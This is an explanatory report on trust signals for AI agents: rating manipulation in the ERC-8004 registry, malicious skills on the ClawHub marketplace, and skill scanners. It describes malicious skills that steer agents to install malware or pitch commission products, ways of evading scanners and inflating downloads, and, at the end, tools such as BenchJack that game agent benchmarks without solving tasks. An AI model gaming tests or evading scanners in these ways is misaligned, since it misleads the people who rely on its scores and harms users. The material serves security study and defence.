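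Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows how little a record can contain. On 30 January, a client gave agent 14645 a score of 80, with no tags and no mention of a task or payment. The comment reads: "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The client may have been praising the ERC-8004 standard rather than the agent.

The validation registry would store the results of independent checks, such as someone repeating the agent's work. It wasn't open when researchers made the measurements below.

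The only rule protecting the ratings is that the contract rejects feedback from the wallet that owns an agent and from any wallet the owner has authorised to manage it. An operator can get around this by opening a new wallet, sending it a few cents for gas and rating the agent from there.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site also limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible. One commenter in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread argued for dropping the authorisation because it discouraged feedback without improving it. The deployed version has neither restriction. Authorisation would have made it harder for strangers to smear an agent, but a dishonest operator could have authorised its own wallets and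 refused the clients it cheated.

### Many registrations, few working agents

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
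| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents had a valid file and a declared service. Some of these may not work, because a file can list a service that doesn't exist. The count also leaves out any working agent whose file didn't use the standard's exact format label. A quarter of the agents on Base had a file without that exact label.

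On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file, and operators had registered 48% of agents in batches. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but the same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on that chain. On Base, 11,800 rated agents (41% of the total) had no file, so a client couldn't learn from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate study by OB-David of Ethereum up to 9 June, found that about 95% of agents had no reviewer, the same share that the figures from Xiong and colleagues imply. It counted 61% of agents as batch registrations, more than the 48% above, possibly because it defined them differently. Agents also rarely rated each other. People who replied to the study pointed out that most dealings take place outside the blockchain, so a lack of recorded ratings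 doesn't prove a lack of business.

Other counts cover different chains and dates. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* reports about 200,000 agents on more than 23 chains, while Jin and Chen (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, analysed 386,665 identities. If most of these are also placeholders, neither total is a good measure of how many agents are looking for work.

Xiong and colleagues argue that a score based on this feedback is useful only if the values are on the same scale, a few bad records can't move the score arbitrarily, each record reflects a real interaction, and manipulation costs more than it earns. They conclude that the reputation registry met none of the four conditions.

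### Values on different scales

The value field can hold almost any number. Clients use it for ratings out of 5, 10 or 100, for yes-or-no answers and for an agent's revenue. On Base, all 2,946 records with the tag "trade" have the value 0, apparently meaning "no". A plain average would count each as the worst possible rating. Of 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 are revenues.

Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. On Ethereum, the 19 records tagged "review" have a median value of 4, but a quarter of the values are 86 or higher, so some clients evidently rated out of 5 and others out of 100. A client who gives 4 out of 5 agrees with one who gives 80 out of 100, but the average of the two numbers is 42.

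Quicknode's website for browsing the registry calculates its own score, counting only values from 0 to 100 with certain tags (Quicknode, 2026). This filter excludes revenues and extreme values, but a rating of 4 out of 5 still falls within the range.

Scores for the same agent also differ between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all averaged above 90 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05). At least one set must therefore be a poor guide to overall quality, unless they measure different things.

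### Moving a mean or a median

The contract's summary function returns the mean of the feedback. Because the value can be enormous, a single record can move that mean anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, an attacker can bring the mean to any target τ with one record of value

(n + 1) × τ − n × m.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9. One additional rating of about −155,000 would reduce that mean to zero. The attack affects only callers who include the attacker's wallet, because the summary function requires them to list the reviewers to count. But newcomers to the market often don't know which reviewers to list, and the simplest choice is to include all of them.

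Limiting ratings to 100 prevents this attack, but an attacker can still add several top ratings. After k ratings of 100, the mean is (n × m + 100 × k) / (n + k). It reaches the target once

k ≥ n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ),

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 needs 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 top ratings to reach 90. The fees come to $0.55 on Ethereum, about 4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and about 3 cents on Base.

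Few agents had 10 or more ratings. The average rated agent had two to seven, depending on the blockchain. One top rating is enough for the median agent, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that 68% to 88% of agents would need five or fewer.

They recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values. An attacker needs to control about half the ratings to move a median anywhere at will, whereas one unlimited value is enough to do this to a mean. But once ratings have to lie between 0 and 100, the median isn't always harder to move:

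| Honest ratings | Attacker's goal | Fake ratings to move the mean | Fake ratings to move the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 80 | Raise the score to 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten of 80 | Raise the score to 95 | 30 | 11 |
| Five of 60 and five of 100 | Raise the score to 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten of 100 | Push the score below 90 | 2 | 10 |

The median protects a well-rated agent from smearing, as the last row shows. It does badly when clients disagree sharply, because one extra rating can move it from one group's scores to the other's. This is a risk on Base, where many feedback values are near 0 and many are at 100. If an agent has a single honest rating of 80, one fake 100 raises both the mean and the median to 90.

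Either rule also needs a limit on how many of each reviewer's ratings count. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. With a limit of one rating per wallet, an attacker would have to open and fund more wallets, which adds a little to the cost.

### Feedback without evidence of a dealing

A feedback file can include a payment reference or identify the task, but 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain had neither. Because some clients might have paid without recording it in the file, Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that the x402 payment protocol uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

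This test counts a payment to anyone, so it can pass reviewers who never paid the agent under review. It can also miss real clients who used a free service, paid in another way or paid from a different wallet. The results are therefore strong evidence that the feedback lacks proof of dealings with the agent, but weaker evidence that those dealings never happened.

The typical fee for one record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. To estimate how much money was at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. Among agents with such payments, the median total was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a record there. This comparison shows that forging a record is cheap, but it doesn't show whether forging is profitable, because the $0.70 is money the agent had already received and nobody has measured how much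 extra business a higher score brings.

Even low fees can be too high for honest clients. On a typical one-cent x402 purchase, a feedback record on Base would add 27% to the client's cost, and one on Ethereum would cost more than five times the purchase. An honest client gains little by paying this fee, but a forger can recover it from later sales.

### Tracing reviewers to a shared funder

A new wallet usually can't pay gas until somebody sends it money. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil attacks. For each reviewer, they found the first wallet to send it the blockchain's own currency, then traced that wallet's first funder where possible. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group, with A at its root. They also joined groups across the three blockchains if the groups shared addresses. They excluded funders that were smart contracts and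 flagged reviewers who shared a root.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain is only 45 wallets, but they wrote nearly all the feedback there. The largest group was 20 wallets with one funder. They wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, including 6,295 records in one day.

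Some of this feedback does not look like an attempt to win clients. The large group on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 in 73% of its records, and removing flagged feedback on that chain raised the scores of most agents that still had feedback. On Base, flagged reviewers rated agents with no file about as readily as agents with a declared service. Some wallets may belong to automated rating services, or to people who hope a project will reward active users. Whatever the motive, their feedback still outweighs the rest.

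Feedback on Ethereum fits the usual idea of manipulation better. There, 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a declared service had flagged feedback. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the flagged records lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points. But honest clients would also mostly rate working agents, and might rate them highly, so this pattern alone doesn't prove fraud.

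### Innocent reasons to share a funder

Strangers can share a funder if they buy currency at the same exchange. Exchanges often pay withdrawals from a few large wallets, which are usually ordinary accounts, so leaving out smart contracts doesn't remove them. Xiong and colleagues don't describe a separate step for exchanges. To use an invented figure, if 75% of honest reviewers on Ethereum got their first funds from a handful of exchanges, the method would flag about 75% of a completely honest crowd, close to the 73.5% it actually flagged.

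A platform can create the same pattern by paying its users' first fees. Several platforms in the study handle registrations for other people. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. This shows that one account can serve thousands of others, though not that Nookplot funded any reviewers.

On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of the feedback records with proof of payment, the same share as among records with no evidence of a dealing. Xiong and colleagues infer that stating a payment doesn't make feedback more trustworthy, since the contract never checks the claim. However, 669 of these records cite a payment that the researchers found on the blockchain. The flags alone can't show whether an operator paid its own agents or the method flagged real clients of a platform that funds its users.

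In some cases, the wallets' behaviour is better evidence that they are not independent. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a shared funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing else. Independent clients are very unlikely to act like this. The main method excludes funding by smart contracts, so the researchers found the Base group only through a separate trace.

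Looking for shared funding can therefore miss attackers as well as flag innocent people. An operator who knows the method can fund each wallet from a different source. Researchers could measure false alarms by applying the method to random wallets that have never used ERC-8004 and by repeating the study without known exchange wallets. Xiong and colleagues report neither test. Their evidence of coordination is convincing for the largest groups on BNB Smart Chain and Base, but the overall percentages aren't reliable estimates of how many reviewers are fake, least of all on Ethereum.

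### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

- A standard test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders and show no reputation for them.
- A public list of tags that fixes each one's unit, range and direction, with one tag for overall ratings.
- A median or trimmed mean, with limits on values and on each reviewer's influence.
- Proof of a payment or task for each record, or at least separate counts of feedback with and without proof.
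- A cost of influencing a score that rises with what the score controls, for example through a deposit that the reviewer can lose.
- A default Sybil filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity, caps each group's influence and stops an owner's whole group from rating its agent.

They haven't built or tested these changes. The live-agent test and the list of tags look fairly safe, because they would remove confusion without excluding many honest clients. The others have drawbacks that depend on the details.

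For instance, checking that the client paid the agent's registered wallet, as the researchers suggest, could reject genuine feedback. In 668 of the 669 traceable cases on Base, the money went to an escrow account that a marketplace uses for all its jobs. The marketplace then pays the agent at an address that doesn't match its registered wallet, so a simple check would reject all 668. For the check to work, the marketplace would have to publish a reliable link between each job, payment and agent.

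Proof of payment also reveals who an agent's clients are. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) warns that ERC-8004 already creates a permanent public record of who deals with whom. A company might accept public feedback on a weather service it uses, but not on the agent that checks its supplier contracts. The paper proposes credentials that would let an agent prove a claim, such as an audit score, without revealing all the data behind it.

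Capping reviewers' influence by funder is difficult when the funder is an exchange. If all customers of a large exchange count as one group, they share the influence of a single reviewer, and an attacker who buys currency there can crowd out honest customers' reviews. Exempting exchanges would let attackers avoid the cap by funding their wallets through them. Verified identities would avoid this problem but would again require trust in an authority.

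### Whether others can do the scoring

De Rossi and colleagues, who designed the registry, expected most scoring to happen outside it. The later draft describes the protocol's contribution as making feedback public in a common format. Other organisations would use that feedback to build reputation systems, including ratings of the reviewers themselves. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised their paper after receiving the team's comments. They accept that the open format is intentional, but they found that the reviewer ratings the designers had hoped for didn't yet exist.

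The designers' position is reasonable regarding the mean. A relying party can calculate a median, ignore values above 100 or count only reviewers it already trusts. The proof that scores treating all identities alike can't resist Sybil attacks doesn't apply to that last option. But no formula can recover evidence that clients never recorded, so if almost no feedback shows what the client bought, a scoring service has to get that information from somewhere else. Relying parties also have to choose among services, and operators will advertise whichever score is highest.

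Several developers in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread have proposed additions. The makers of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, run their own version of the registry, which doesn't calculate an overall score. Each rating includes a fingerprint of the published rules behind it, so a relying party can select ratings made under rules it has read. This would help with differing scales, but a reviewer can still apply good rules dishonestly.

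AgentBond suggests scoring agents by completed payments, disputes and lost deposits. It says nobody can fake this record because every part of it is a blockchain transaction. But an operator can hire its own agent from another wallet, losing only the fees.

### The unfinished validation registry

Independent checks could provide some of the missing evidence, but progress has been slow. Live Bitcoin News reported at the launch that the validation registry was still under technical review and closed to users. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three main networks by 13 May. In July, 0G Labs (2026), whose blockchain had just adopted the official contracts, said it had deployed only the identity and reputation registries and that the standard was still a draft. According to Chain.Love's guide, the rules for validation are still under discussion and will change.

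The current interface would let operators choose a lenient validator, because the agent's owner or manager requests the check and names who will perform it. Factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors in much the same way. In the *ERC-8004* thread, developers have proposed an extension in which a network of validators answers a request together. This would help if the operator couldn't choose the network's members.

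Validation scores could also have the problem of different scales. A validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. One system in the discussion would give 100 if an agent wins a dispute over a computation and 0 if it loses. Another developer's service returned 78 as a confidence score for its judgement of a proposed action. Averaging the two would be meaningless, so the service's developer suggests labelling each result with the type of check behind it.

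The labels would also have to state exactly what the validator verified. Participants in the thread distinguish between proving what data an agent received, that its owner authorised an action, and which software carried it out. Only proof of the software would reveal that an operator had secretly switched to a cheaper model. One developer says his system already covers most of the other steps but can't provide this proof, which would require secure hardware or a cryptographic proof of the computation.

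## Measurements and incidents in agent skill marketplaces

Most ERC-8004 entries are placeholders, so a forged rating there may never mislead anyone, but a forged signal on ClawHub, the public skill marketplace for OpenClaw, can lead strangers to run malware. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, often with access to their email, files and passwords. It became very popular in early 2026, and attackers were uploading malicious skills by late January.

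### How a skill gets onto ClawHub

To publish a skill, a developer signs in with an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and uses a single command to upload a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, a guide to the marketplace, anyone can publish if their GitHub account is old enough. ClawHub runs automated checks on uploads.

A skill's page shows its publisher, version history, downloads, stars (which users give to skills they like) and latest scan result. Users can also leave the choice to their agent, which searches ClawHub and compares the names, descriptions and scores of the results. The score depends partly on downloads, as Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains.

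The evidence from ClawHub bears on how to rate agents, even though skills are add-ons rather than agents. Download counts and user feedback work in much the same way for both, as do the tricks for inflating them. Skills are easier to scan because the scanner can read the files users install, whereas an agent's code usually stays on its operator's computers. Scanners that do badly on skills are therefore unlikely to do better on agents. The studies below cover honesty and safety but not competence, since none measured whether skills do their job well.

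### The ClawHavoc campaign

Around the start of February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious ones, of which 335 apparently came from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills advertised features such as video summaries or cryptocurrency tracking, and their instructions looked professional. But a prerequisites section told users to first install a helper program, which was malware. The Mac version stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners couldn't inspect.

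The skill itself contained little more than text and a link, so a scanner searching it for harmful code had almost nothing to find.

Published counts of the malicious skills differ because they cover different things:

| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi, early February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 on the marketplace at the time |
| 824 | Koi, 16 February | Malicious skills found after the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 |
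| 1,184 | Antiy, 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's whole history, from 12 accounts |

The largest count, 1,184, comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. This figure includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, and it may count several versions of one skill separately. It also includes a few skills that Koi placed outside the campaign, such as a fake weather assistant that stole users' access keys for AI services. It is therefore a reasonable total for malicious uploads up to that date, but not for the ClawHavoc campaign alone or for the malicious skills available at any one time.

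Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, and one of them published 354 skills in a single day. According to Antiy, publishers only needed a GitHub account that was at least a week old. If ClawHub had also limited each account to five new skills a day, the attacker would have needed 71 accounts to publish as many that day.

OpenClaw's developers removed many of the skills by hand and let users report others. Any skill that three different users reported was hidden automatically, and each user could have 20 reports open at once. The rule also made it easy to attack rivals with false reports, since somebody with three accounts could hide 20 of their skills.

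### Two demonstrations of inflated download counts

The ClawHavoc attackers relied on publishing many skills with attractive names. Two demonstrations showed that an attacker could instead push a single skill to the top of the rankings.

In January, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a harmless backdoor and raised its download count to over 4,000, according to The Stack. The marketplace counted every request without checking whether they came from the same person, so a short program could raise the count by repeating the request. The skill reached the top of the download charts, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly stopped the experiment.

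By March, the normal download route limited how fast anyone could send requests and counted at most one download of each skill per hour from each user or IP address. But Silverfort's researchers found that the developers had accidentally left an internal function open to the public, and it added to the download count without any of these checks.

The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then used this function to request more than 20,000 downloads. Within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six days they recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, some of them at public companies. Each execution sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's network name, and a real attacker could have taken far more. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars, it picked theirs and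 cited the skill's high score.

The 3,900 executions don't mean 3,900 victims, because one agent can run a skill many times. Silverfort also didn't publish an identical skill without the fake downloads for comparison. Still, a new skill showing its true count of zero downloads would probably have attracted few users in six days.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours. An attacker can still send fake downloads through the normal route. If the hourly limit is the main obstacle, an attacker with 100 internet addresses could add up to 2,400 downloads a day and reach 20,000 in just over eight days. The fix therefore raised the cost of manipulation from almost nothing to roughly the price of renting 100 addresses for that long, which is probably small compared with the value of a stolen cryptocurrency wallet.

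These flaws also make it hard to tell how many people the real attacks reached. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 malicious skills that were still available on 5 February. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) gives 247,693 installations for ClawHavoc as a whole. Neither figure is good evidence of the number of victims, because attackers had the same reason as the researchers to inflate their counts, and doing so was easy at the time.

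### Many downloads and little feedback

User feedback could compensate for unreliable download counts if enough people gave it. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined all 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub on 22 June and found that 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. But half of the skills had more than 515 downloads, so lack of use alone doesn't explain the lack of feedback, unless many downloads were automatic or fake.

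Most of these skills could do real damage if they were malicious. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of each readable skill for signs of 12 sensitive abilities, such as running commands, using the network or reading passwords, and found signs of at least one in 85% of the skills. The matches show that few skills are limited enough to go unchecked, but they aren't evidence of bad intent, since a calendar skill needs the network too.

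Popularity was also a poor guide to which skills would stay on the marketplace. Among skills created by 20 March and still listed in June, those with more downloads were more likely to have disappeared by July, even after Xiong and Zhang accounted for age. Moderators may pay more attention to popular skills, or the publishers may have withdrawn them. Across the full June list, without adjusting for age, skills with more downloads were less likely to disappear. A marketplace that used one month's data to build downloads into a trust score could find the relationship reversed a few months later.

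Sometime between March and June, ClawHub stopped displaying the few comments that exist, and each page now shows only the number of comments.

### Three scanners with different suspects

With so little feedback, users depend heavily on scanners. Xiong and Zhang compared the three that ClawHub was using in June:

- a language model that read the skill and judged its risks
- a set of fixed rules that searched for dangerous patterns
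- VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs

All three scanners gave usable results for 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. Nearly all the flags were "suspicious" rather than "malicious".

Because disagreement alone doesn't show which scanner was wrong, Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The researchers drew the sample from 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archive from March. The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, and settled disagreements by discussion.

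| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns it caught | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |

Running all three didn't close the gap, because the reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

The results apply to less than half a percent of the skills that all three scanners covered, and only to skills that hadn't changed since March and were still listed in June. Moderators had probably removed the most obvious malware by then, so the scanners might have done better on a sample from February. VirusTotal in particular looks mainly for known malware, while the reviewers were also asked to consider risks to privacy and money.

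The marketplace's own data show the same lack of overlap. OpenClaw published scan results for 67,453 skills in June, when it added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, compared with 7.8% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the fixed rules. In a process called ClawScan, a language model then weighed the three results with other information and judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these, but SkillSpector had flagged only 14.

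This isn't a fair test of the two scanners, because ClawScan received their results before classifying each skill. If it weighted VirusTotal's warnings heavily, VirusTotal would look accurate even if it wasn't. OpenClaw attributes the differences to the scanners looking for different risks, which is plausible. But only an independent judgement of each skill could show how many of their flags were correct.

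### Testing six detectors on known cases

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) later tested six detectors, four of them in use on skill marketplaces, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. The skills' makers or reviewers had already classified them. The table shows each detector with the language model, out of three, that gave the best overall result, or with no model if the detector uses only fixed rules.

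| Detector | Marketplace that uses it | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-scanner | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security (rules only) | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |

The best detector overall, skill-vetter, is itself a skill, with instructions for a coding agent to read another skill's files, compare its permissions with its stated purpose and decide whether to install it. Its best result came with a cheap model, at about a tenth of a cent per skill, or roughly $12 for 10,000 skills. With GPT-5.4 it cost about 51 cents per skill and flagged 31% of the benign ones, so using a more expensive model doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

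Yang and colleagues read the detectors' reports to find out what caused the errors. The most common cause of false alarms, at 36% of the findings they examined, was access to passwords, keys or local settings. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is how such services normally identify customers. Another 19% of the findings concerned code that an attacker might exploit, usually without evidence that an attacker could reach it. Other false alarms came from chance matches with suspicious words, or from poor documentation.

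Detectors with fixed rules mostly missed attacks because they failed to recognise them, often because the attack consisted of ordinary sentences instead of code. When detectors with a language model missed an attack, they had usually detected it but not blocked it (64% to 90% of misses, depending on the detector). In 92 cases, skill-vetter recognised malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill's files contained no program to carry them out. ClawHavoc also left the program out of the skill's files and sent users elsewhere to get it. A fake video summariser on Koi's February list still got past skill-scanner with one of the models because the model treated the malicious download as a normal installation step.

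Size limits caused other misses. In 39 cases, skill-scanner left the instructions out of the language model's review because they were too long. At least one attacker had already exploited such a limit. *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026) describes a skill called omnicogg that hid a malicious command in a 22-megabyte file made up almost entirely of padding. One scanner cleared the skill, and ClawHub's gave it only a medium warning, apparently because both skipped or cut short the large file. A marketplace could stop this trick by refusing to list any skill that its scanners can't read in full, though this would also exclude some large legitimate skills.

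Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues repeated the scans three times on a set of skills from public marketplaces, AI-Infra-Guard's verdicts changed for 64% of the skills and SkillSpector's for 57%. If a marketplace relied on either scanner, a publisher could resubmit a rejected skill with a trivial change. A malicious skill with a one-in-five chance of passing each attempt would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through within five. The marketplace could prevent this by counting rejected attempts against the publisher.

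*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that simpler methods missed up to 89% of malicious skills in the researchers' own collection. They propose running suspicious skills in a sandbox and recording what the agent does. A recorded theft is much stronger evidence than a suspicious sentence. But their system runs a skill only if both a language model and another scanner have flagged it, so the sandbox can confirm a suspicion but can't catch an attack that either of them missed.

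### Why the detectors did better in the later test

A scanner that catches 61% of problems in one study may be about as good as a detector that catches 93% in another, because the tasks in the two studies were very different.

Yang and colleagues asked whether a skill was malicious, meaning designed to harm its user. They left out skills whose intent was unclear and skills that were risky but not meant to do harm. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so they kept the borderline cases. These are much harder for scanners to classify correctly, and the reviewers could reasonably disagree about some of them.

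Researchers had written 643 of the 886 malicious skills in the later test, often by repeating a limited set of patterns. Detectors generally did worse on skills from real marketplaces, and their results varied more. The 7.0% and 6.3% also come from the best of 16 combinations of detector, settings and model, whereas Xiong and Zhang measured whatever ClawHub was using.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve skill-vetter by rewriting its instructions, and tested both versions on a dataset they hadn't used before. With the model that had missed only 7.0%, the original version now missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71%. The new instructions helped in eight of nine comparisons but made this result slightly worse. The 7.0% from one test is therefore a poor predictor of how many new attacks the detector would miss.

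### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even if the better figures held everywhere, most of the alarms would be false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious. Skill-vetter would flag 93 of the 100 malicious skills and 6.3% of the 9,900 benign ones, or about 624. Only 93 of the 717 alarms, or 13%, would be real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

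where p is the share of skills that are malicious, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of benign skills that it flags. The result depends heavily on p:

| Malicious share of 10,000 skills | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, as in Koi's first audit | 1,116 | 554 | 67% |
| 1% | 93 | 624 | 13% |
| 0.3%, as in OpenClaw's June data | 28 | 628 | 4% |

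The same detector would have been very useful in the first week of February, but by June most of its alarms would have been false. As a marketplace gets better at keeping attackers out, each remaining alarm is less likely to be correct.

At 1%, a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would reject 624 harmless ones to stop 93 attacks. If people instead spent ten minutes reviewing each flagged skill, the work would take about 120 hours. An attacker could lengthen the review queue by uploading hundreds of harmless skills that look suspicious.

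ClawHub's own rules limit false alarms by flagging very few skills. They would catch only about seven of the 100 malicious skills, but they raised no false alarms on the 591 benign skills in the test. A test of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%, which would mean 50 false alarms here. Fixed rules like these suit automatic blocking, while a more sensitive detector can flag skills for people to examine.

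If users are shown the warnings and left to decide, they will probably learn to ignore them because they are so frequent. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills they collected from ClawHub. O'Reilly told The Stack that people also stop reading permission requests after the first few.

### What ClawHub changed and whether it helped

ClawHub added its first outside scanner within weeks of ClawHavoc. OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every new skill and rescan all active ones daily. ClawHub would approve skills that VirusTotal judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and block malicious ones. In the same announcement, OpenClaw named O'Reilly as the project's lead security adviser and acknowledged that the scan would miss some malicious instructions written in ordinary language.

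In June, OpenClaw added SkillSpector and a "Skill Card" for each skill, which lists its publisher, abilities and scan findings. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the public audit combines SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawScan's own analysis. VirusTotal is no longer on the list. ClawScan checks whether a skill's abilities fit its stated purpose, which addresses the most common cause of false alarms in the test by Yang and colleagues.

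According to an error message quoted in a user's guide on ClawHub, publishers now need a GitHub account at least 14 days old, so the minimum age has apparently doubled since February. The longer wait slows whitewashing by a publisher who has just lost an account but hardly affects one who registered several in advance. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for abusive publishers, who first receive a warning and may then lose their account automatically.

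The crude attacks became rarer. Koi classified 12% of skills as malicious in early February, and ClawScan classified 0.3% as malicious in June. Tencent scanned nearly 50,000 skills in April and found that most of the openly malicious ones had gone. However, Koi and ClawScan used different methods, and ClawScan's figure excludes any attacks it missed. ClawHub also introduced its defences one after another while the marketplace was growing rapidly, so the fall could be due to scanning, the manual removals, attackers losing interest or the many new legitimate skills.

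More careful attackers still got through. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May. Two used the ClawHavoc trick of a fake prerequisite, and one of those had passed ClawHub's audit. Another, omnicogg, was still available in mid-May, more than two months after Cohen publicly described it. Either a working scanner or a response to Cohen's report would have helped in that case.

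The other two skills contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. It fetched the product list from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after the skill had passed checks. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token that the skill's operator had already bought cheaply. OpenClaw removed all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that attacks survived but not how common they were.

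Tencent found a similar weakness in a skill presented as a data-recovery tool. The skill had passed ClawHub's checks, but it downloaded material from a remote server and could run any program the server sent. The server was no longer responding, so the researchers simulated its reply. The skill's script was named "poc", a common abbreviation for "proof of concept", so it may have been another researcher's demonstration. Tencent's own scanner flagged the skill, a result Tencent has an interest in publicizing.

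Some publishers also upload far more skills than one person could plausibly write. Tencent found an account that had published 955 in three months, or more than ten a day, probably by filling in a template. Three other accounts with nearly identical names had published 551 between them. Mass production doesn't prove dishonesty, but Tencent warns that the same methods could produce malicious skills in bulk.

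## Controlled tests of automated checks on agents

Relying parties use test scores to judge whether an agent is good at its job, because skill scanners don't measure that. Using a score such as "solved 91% of the tasks" in a purchasing program means assuming that the agent did the work, that it would succeed again, and that the agent on sale is the one that took the test. Experiments published in 2026 give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

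### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on a program that took eight well-known agent benchmarks without trying to solve any of their tasks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the program scored at or near 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, where agents operate desktop software.

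A month later, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) described BenchJack, a tool that automates the search for such exploits. It uses an AI coding agent to study a benchmark, list its flaws and build a program that exploits them. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model taking the test. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks; the exception was AgentBench, where it scored below 90%. OSWorld's lower score in April therefore reflects the limits of the first program more than the security of the benchmark.

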